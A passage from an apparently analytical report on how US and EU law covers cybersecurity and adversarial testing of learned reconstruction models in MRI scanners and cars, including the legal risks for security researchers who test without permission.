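In the United States, the main binding rule for scanners is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains that since March 2023, manufacturers seeking permission to sell a "cyber device" have had to show that it meets the section's cybersecurity requirements. A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet, and has features an attacker might exploit. Many new MRI scanners probably fit this definition.

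The manufacturer must have a plan for handling vulnerabilities that emerge after the sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure. It must also provide security updates and list the device's software components. These duties begin with an application to the FDA, so they may not cover an old scanner whose manufacturer has no reason to apply again.

The rest of the guidance is advice, in which "should" means that FDA recommends something. One recommendation that could matter for restoration is that manufacturers treat the exploitation of known vulnerabilities as a reasonably foreseeable failure and address it in the design. A published attack on a similar reconstruction network arguably counts as a known vulnerability, and an FDA reviewer could ask what the manufacturer has done about it.

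General security testing might not reveal that a system is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. The 2023 edition of the FDA guidance recommended penetration tests and tests with malformed or unexpected inputs. A malformed file typically breaks the rules of its format, whereas an attacked scan follows them and looks ordinary, so a manufacturer could run all the usual tests without trying an adversarial perturbation. FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices came closer to covering these attacks by listing inputs crafted to deceive a model among the threats to consider.

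FDA's separate 2016 guidance covers devices already in use. When a vulnerability poses an unacceptable risk to patients, a manufacturer can avoid one kind of formal report to FDA if it tells customers within 30 days and reduces the risk to an acceptable level within 60. The manufacturer must also belong to an organisation that shares security information, and the flaw must not be known to have caused any deaths or serious injuries. For a flaw in a reconstruction network, restricting access to the raw data may be the only realistic way to meet the 60-day limit.

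Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is more explicit. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components, and inputs designed to make the model err. These categories cover attacks like BadSR, AdvSR and the k-space perturbation. Article 9 separately requires providers to test high-risk systems. Together, they give a strong reason to run adversarial tests, but neither article mentions image restoration or specifies an attack, a perturbation size or a pass mark.

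According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed these high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices. An MRI scanner needs an outside assessment before it goes on sale in the EU, so its learned reconstruction would probably count as high-risk if it affects safety. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

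Even the 2028 date is uncertain for scanners. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to the part of the AI Act where Article 15's requirements don't apply directly. Cars are already in that part, so the requirements can apply to them only through later vehicle legislation.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including risk management, information security and validation, and to report serious incidents. A safety assessor could reasonably argue that the state of the art now includes adversarial tests, but the regulation doesn't mention them. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products, excludes products covered by the medical device or vehicle safety regulations. It could still apply to super-resolution software sold for other purposes.

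For cars, the EU applies UN Regulation No. 155, which requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks and test their protective measures before approval. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, publishes voluntary cybersecurity advice for manufacturers.

| Rule | MRI scanners | Cars | Adversarial tests of restoration models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 524B | Applies to new internet-capable devices | Doesn't apply | Not named |
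| FDA's 2026 guidance | Advice | Doesn't apply | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Probably from August 2028, unless the law changes | Indirect | Measures against adversarial inputs "where appropriate"; no set test |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Applies | Doesn't apply | Not named |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Excluded | Excluded | Not required |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Doesn't apply | Applies in the EU | Security tests required, but this kind not named |

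A hospital can ask a manufacturer for more than the law requires. The purchase contract could oblige the manufacturer to test each software version against named attacks and share the results, and these terms could take effect years before Article 15.

### Testing without the manufacturer's permission

The main American law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. It prohibits obtaining information from a computer without authorisation, and intentionally damaging one. It defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data", which could include a change to k-space too small to see.

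The penalties are much higher in medicine. Unauthorised access to information carries up to one year in prison for a basic first offence. Intentional damage carries up to ten years if it impairs, or could impair, one person's diagnosis or care, and up to 20 if it recklessly causes serious injury. Testing a scanner in clinical use is therefore far riskier for both researcher and patients than testing an isolated copy.

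Under the Department of Justice's 2022 charging policy, *9-48.000*, federal prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was carrying out, and intended, good-faith security research. The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, and in a way designed to avoid harm. The results must be used mainly to make that class of device, or its users, safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

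The policy also limits charges based on breaches of contract. For example, prosecutors generally won't treat violating a website's terms of service as a crime. But if the owner of a computer sends an unambiguous written order to stop, the Department of Justice will treat further access as unauthorised.

The policy guides federal prosecutors but gives researchers no right they can enforce in court. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue within two years if the conduct meets certain conditions, such as potentially affecting medical care.

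Copyright law also prohibits bypassing digital locks on software. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) exempts good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer system whose owner or operator has authorised the work. The research must take place in an environment designed to avoid harm. The exemption lasts three years from 28 October 2024, so researchers planning a long project need to check whether it will continue. It is not a defence under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

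The security research exemption may not completely cover the reconstruction network, either. It refers to "computer programs", while the neighbouring exemption for repairing medical devices also mentions "related data files". If a scanner stores its network's weights in a data file, the manufacturer could argue that only the repair exemption covers them. The same rulemaking refused a separate exemption for research on harmful output from generative AI. The official in charge found that the main obstacle was the platforms' control over access, which a copyright exemption wouldn't remove. Someone testing a restoration model that runs only on a company's servers would face the same obstacle.

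| Test in the United States | Risk under the hacking law | Copyright exemption | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model on the researcher's own computer | Very low | Usually unnecessary | Licence terms |
| Second-hand scanner, tested offline | Low | May apply | Software licence; possible dispute over weights |
| Hospital's scanner, with only the hospital's permission | Low if the hospital can authorise the access | May apply | Contract claims by the manufacturer |
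| Hospital's scanner or a company's server, with nobody's permission | High | Doesn't apply | Prosecution, lawsuits and possible harm to patients |

EU countries must criminalise intentional, unauthorised access to computer systems, at least in serious cases. The EU's NIS2 Directive also requires each country to appoint a coordinator for vulnerability disclosure, but it doesn't give researchers immunity. Since 2023, Belgian law has protected researchers who test systems without permission, provided that they intend no harm, do only what is necessary, report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity authority, and get the authority's consent before publishing.
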